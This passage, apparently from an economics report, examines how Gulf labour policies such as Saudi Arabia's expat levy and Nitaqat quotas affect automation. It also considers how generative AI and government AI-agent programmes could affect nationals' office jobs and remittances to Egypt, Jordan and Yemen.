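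Tied visas are only part of the reason labour is cheap. If a cleaner stays for two contracts of equal length and earns 10 per cent more in the second, wage costs over the whole stay rise by only 5 per cent, or less if the employer cuts the starting wage. So the reform can have done little to make machines more attractive. The wage gap between Dubai and South Asia, the source of most of the Emirates' migrants, matters much more. Levies and hiring quotas act on that gap directly.

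### The Saudi levy on foreign workers

Saudi Arabia introduced a monthly levy on foreign workers in 2017. Firms with more foreign than Saudi staff paid 400 riyals ($107) per foreign worker at first and 800 riyals ($213) by 2020. Alkhowaiter calculates that the levy raised the cost of an average foreign worker by 53 per cent.

An increase of that size can change whether an employer buys a machine. The table uses Alkhowaiter's costs and a hypothetical cleaning machine that costs $12,000 a year and does the work of two people.

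| Who cleans the building | Monthly cost per worker | Two workers for a year | Cheaper than the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign workers, no levy | $400 | $9,600 | Yes |
| Foreign workers, 2020 levy | $613 | $14,712 | No |
| Saudis on the minimum wage | $800 | $19,200 | No |

The levy is the same for every worker, so it is largest relative to the lowest wages. It equals 53 per cent of a wage of 1,500 riyals but only 8 per cent of a wage of 10,000. The number of foreign workers earning 1,500 riyals or less fell by a quarter between late 2017 and late 2020, from 5.8 million to 4.3 million.

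Private firms in Saudi Arabia employed 1.86 million fewer foreign workers at the end of 2020 than in mid-2017, but only about 137,500 more Saudis. Alkhowaiter suggests that firms turned to automation, but adds that confirming this would require data on individual firms and workers.

Differences between industries suggest another explanation. Construction lost 1.8 million foreign workers, but it also lost 157,000 Saudis, whom the levy should have made more attractive to employers. A slump in building would reduce employment of both groups, and the period includes the first year of the pandemic. Retail lost about 600,000 foreign workers and gained some 33,500 Saudis, mostly women, which looks more like one group of workers replacing another. The figures for both industries leave out how many machines firms bought.

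In December 2025 the government abolished the levy for licensed factories, Capital News (2025) reports. An article in the Saudi Gazette argued that factories could spend the savings on automation. At the highest rate, a factory with 100 foreign workers would save about $256,000 a year, which could help it automate if it is short of cash. But each of those workers would also cost $2,556 less a year, so replacing one with a machine would save less than before. Factories may also have little new money to spend, since the government had already suspended the levy in January 2020, according to Capital News.

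### Hiring quotas for nationals

All six Gulf states have quotas for employing nationals. Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat ("bands") programme, which began in 2011, was among the first to be strictly enforced on a large scale. It covered private firms with at least ten employees and set targets by industry and firm size.

A construction firm with 50 to 499 employees, for example, was in the Red band if Saudis made up less than 2 per cent of its staff, Yellow from 2 to 6 per cent, Green from 6 to 28 per cent, and Platinum above that. Green and Platinum firms could get visas quickly and recruit foreign workers from firms in the lower bands. Red firms could get no new visas and soon could not renew existing ones.

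The quota works like a hidden tax on foreign labour. With a quota of q, a firm can employ (1 − q)/q foreigners for each Saudi employee, which is about 16 when the quota is 6 per cent and about 5 when it is 17 per cent. If a Saudi costs $400 a month more than a foreigner who does the same work, the quota adds about $26 a month to the cost of each foreign worker at 6 per cent and $82 at 17 per cent. Both are well below the later levy of $213.

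Machines could also help a firm meet its quota. A contractor with 5 Saudi and 95 foreign workers is in the Yellow band. It can reach Green by replacing 17 foreigners with machines, which leaves 5 Saudis in a workforce of 83, but replacing one foreigner with a Saudi is usually easier.

Peck compared firms just below and just above the thresholds, using the labour ministry's weekly records, and made a rougher estimate of the programme's total effect. Over 16 months, Nitaqat added about 63,000 Saudi workers to existing firms, but caused about 11,000 firms to close and left the surviving firms with 948,000 fewer workers than they would otherwise have had. That is about 15 jobs lost for each Saudi hired. Foreign employment across the private sector still grew by 467,000, because the economy was expanding. Some of the firms counted as closed may have merged or re-registered under another name.

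The costs fell mostly on firms that had employed no Saudis before, which were 74 per cent of the total. To hire their first Saudi, these firms might have to find new ways to recruit, or build the separate work spaces that the law then required for women.

### Did dearer foreign labour lead firms to automate?

When the United States stopped admitting Mexican farm workers, tomato growers quickly bought harvesting machines. There is little evidence of a similar response in Saudi Arabia. Peck's study measures staffing, firm size and closures, but not equipment.

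The best indirect test of whether firms automated comes from Cortés and colleagues, who compared exporters above and below their quotas. Exporters tend to use more capital and technology than other firms, so they are the most likely to automate. A year after the announcement, exporters that had been below the quota employed 10 per cent fewer people than those above it, and the value of their exports was 14 per cent lower. Automation should have raised output per worker, but exports per worker did not rise and may have fallen. Exports and employment stayed lower for at least three years.

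Exports are only part of these firms' sales, so their total output per worker might have changed differently. The ministry also imposed full sanctions on Red firms within 25 weeks and on Yellow firms within 38, which left them little time to order machines and reorganise production around them. A slow, predictable rise in labour costs might lead to more automation than a sudden shortage of visas.

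Aldubayan estimates in a doctoral thesis how easily Saudi firms can replace foreign labour with a combination of Saudi labour and capital. The elasticity of substitution is between 0.5 and 0.6 for big firms, so the 53 per cent increase from the levy would cut their use of foreign labour by roughly a fifth relative to that combination. That leaves some room for automation, but the estimate doesn't separate machines from Saudi workers.

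Available technology probably matters as much as price. Contractors have no machine that replaces bricklayers, plasterers and pipefitters as completely as the mechanical harvester replaced tomato pickers. Contractors that lose their foreign workers may have to build less, as American asparagus growers had to plant less.

In 2025 Saudi Arabia also began sorting foreign workers into high-skill, skilled and basic groups by qualifications, experience, technical ability, pay and age. A lawyer quoted by the Saudi Gazette said the system would bring in specialists for new industries and reduce reliance on traditional ones. If the government uses it to restrict the number of basic workers for many years, contractors will have a stronger reason to invest in machines than they had under Nitaqat.

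### AI and the jobs young nationals want

Gulf employers have been much quicker to take up AI than to replace manual workers with machines. The Emirates has one of the world's highest rates of ChatGPT use among internet users, and the ILO expects the Gulf to be more exposed to generative AI than its poorer neighbours. Low wages for construction workers do not slow the adoption of software that does office tasks such as writing letters.

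Robots would mainly replace migrants in the Gulf, while generative AI can do much of the office work that young citizens seek. In 2011, Saudis held 80 per cent of jobs in financial institutions and 76 per cent in oil and gas, but less than 5 per cent in farming and maintenance. Peck notes that nationals were most common in industries where women could work and in clerical occupations that need skills similar to those in public-sector jobs.

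Nationals also cost more, so replacing them with software saves more. On a 48-hour week, a Saudi on the minimum wage costs about $4 an hour and an average foreign worker about $2. An AI agent for simple telephone calls costs about as much as a worker at $2 to $6 an hour, so it is already competitive with many Saudi call-centre agents.

Quotas give nationals in private firms some protection from automation. If a contractor with 6 Saudis among 100 staff replaces one of them with software, its Saudi share falls to about 5 per cent and it loses easy access to visas. If it replaces a foreign accountant instead, its Saudi share rises. Gulf firms that automate office work therefore have good reason to start with migrants' jobs.

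This protection may keep Saudis employed without giving them much work to do. Peck mentions reports that some firms paid Saudis the minimum wage only to register their identity numbers. As software takes over clerical tasks, more firms might pay Saudi clerks just to obtain visas for foreign workers, and young graduates in such posts would learn little.

Visa rules do not prevent automation in government. The Emirates announced in April 2026 that they would move half of federal government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the agents are to carry out tasks and make decisions by themselves, and the aims include lower operating costs. The government will judge ministers and directors partly on how fast they adopt the technology, which gives them a strong incentive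 to act quickly but could also lead them to use agents where these save little.

Dubai has its own programme to assess hundreds of possible uses of AI agents in 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

The federal government presents the change as augmentation and plans to train all its staff. In November 2026 it signed partnerships with nine technology companies, including Microsoft and Google Cloud, to help it teach more than 80,000 employees to use AI agents (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). Neither announcement mentions layoffs or sets a target for staff numbers.

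If AI agents made 8,000 of a government's 80,000 posts unnecessary and 4 per cent of staff left each year, the government could cut those posts without layoffs by freezing recruitment for two and a half years. Gulf governments may choose not to, because public employment is how they share oil revenue with citizens, and they can afford to keep recruiting for longer than Egypt or Jordan. But they introduced quotas for citizens in private firms because they could no longer put every graduate on the public payroll, and software that does the work of junior officials weakens the case for hiring more of them.

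In *AI skills emerge as new advantage for Emiratis entering UAE workforce* (Al Shouk, 2026), Emirati students at a Dubai career fair said they thought future jobs would require knowledge of AI. These skills could give an applicant an advantage over others, but they don't increase the number of vacancies.

### The countries that send workers

If Gulf employers need fewer migrants, the loss falls largely on families abroad. For *The Benefits and Costs of Guest Worker Programs*, Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2023) worked with construction companies and the Emirates' labour ministry to offer jobs at random to some of several thousand applicants in India. Those who received an offer earned 30 per cent more than those who did not. The gain for people who went is probably larger, because the average includes any who turned the offer down.

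The number of low-paid foreign workers in Saudi Arabia fell by 1.4 million. If this was entirely because workers left the country, and each had been sending home $150 a month, families abroad would have lost about $2.6 billion a year.

Egypt, Jordan and Yemen all depend on money from workers in the Gulf, but they face different threats. Many Yemenis there do manual work, so the main dangers are levies, restrictions on basic labour and construction slumps. Jordan sends many graduates, who could lose office jobs to nationals or software. Egypt sends labourers as well as teachers and accountants, so it is exposed to both sets of threats. Because quotas encourage firms to automate migrants' office jobs before those of citizens, an Egyptian accountant in Jeddah may be at more risk from AI than a Saudi colleague doing the same job.

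Remittances also support work at home. A family in the Nile Delta spends money sent from Kuwait on building a house, on school fees and in local shops, and Egypt uses the foreign currency to pay for imports. If workers come home, their families lose that income and the local labour market gains more job seekers. Small informal businesses, which usually take in people without formal jobs, would have more people to absorb and fewer customers.
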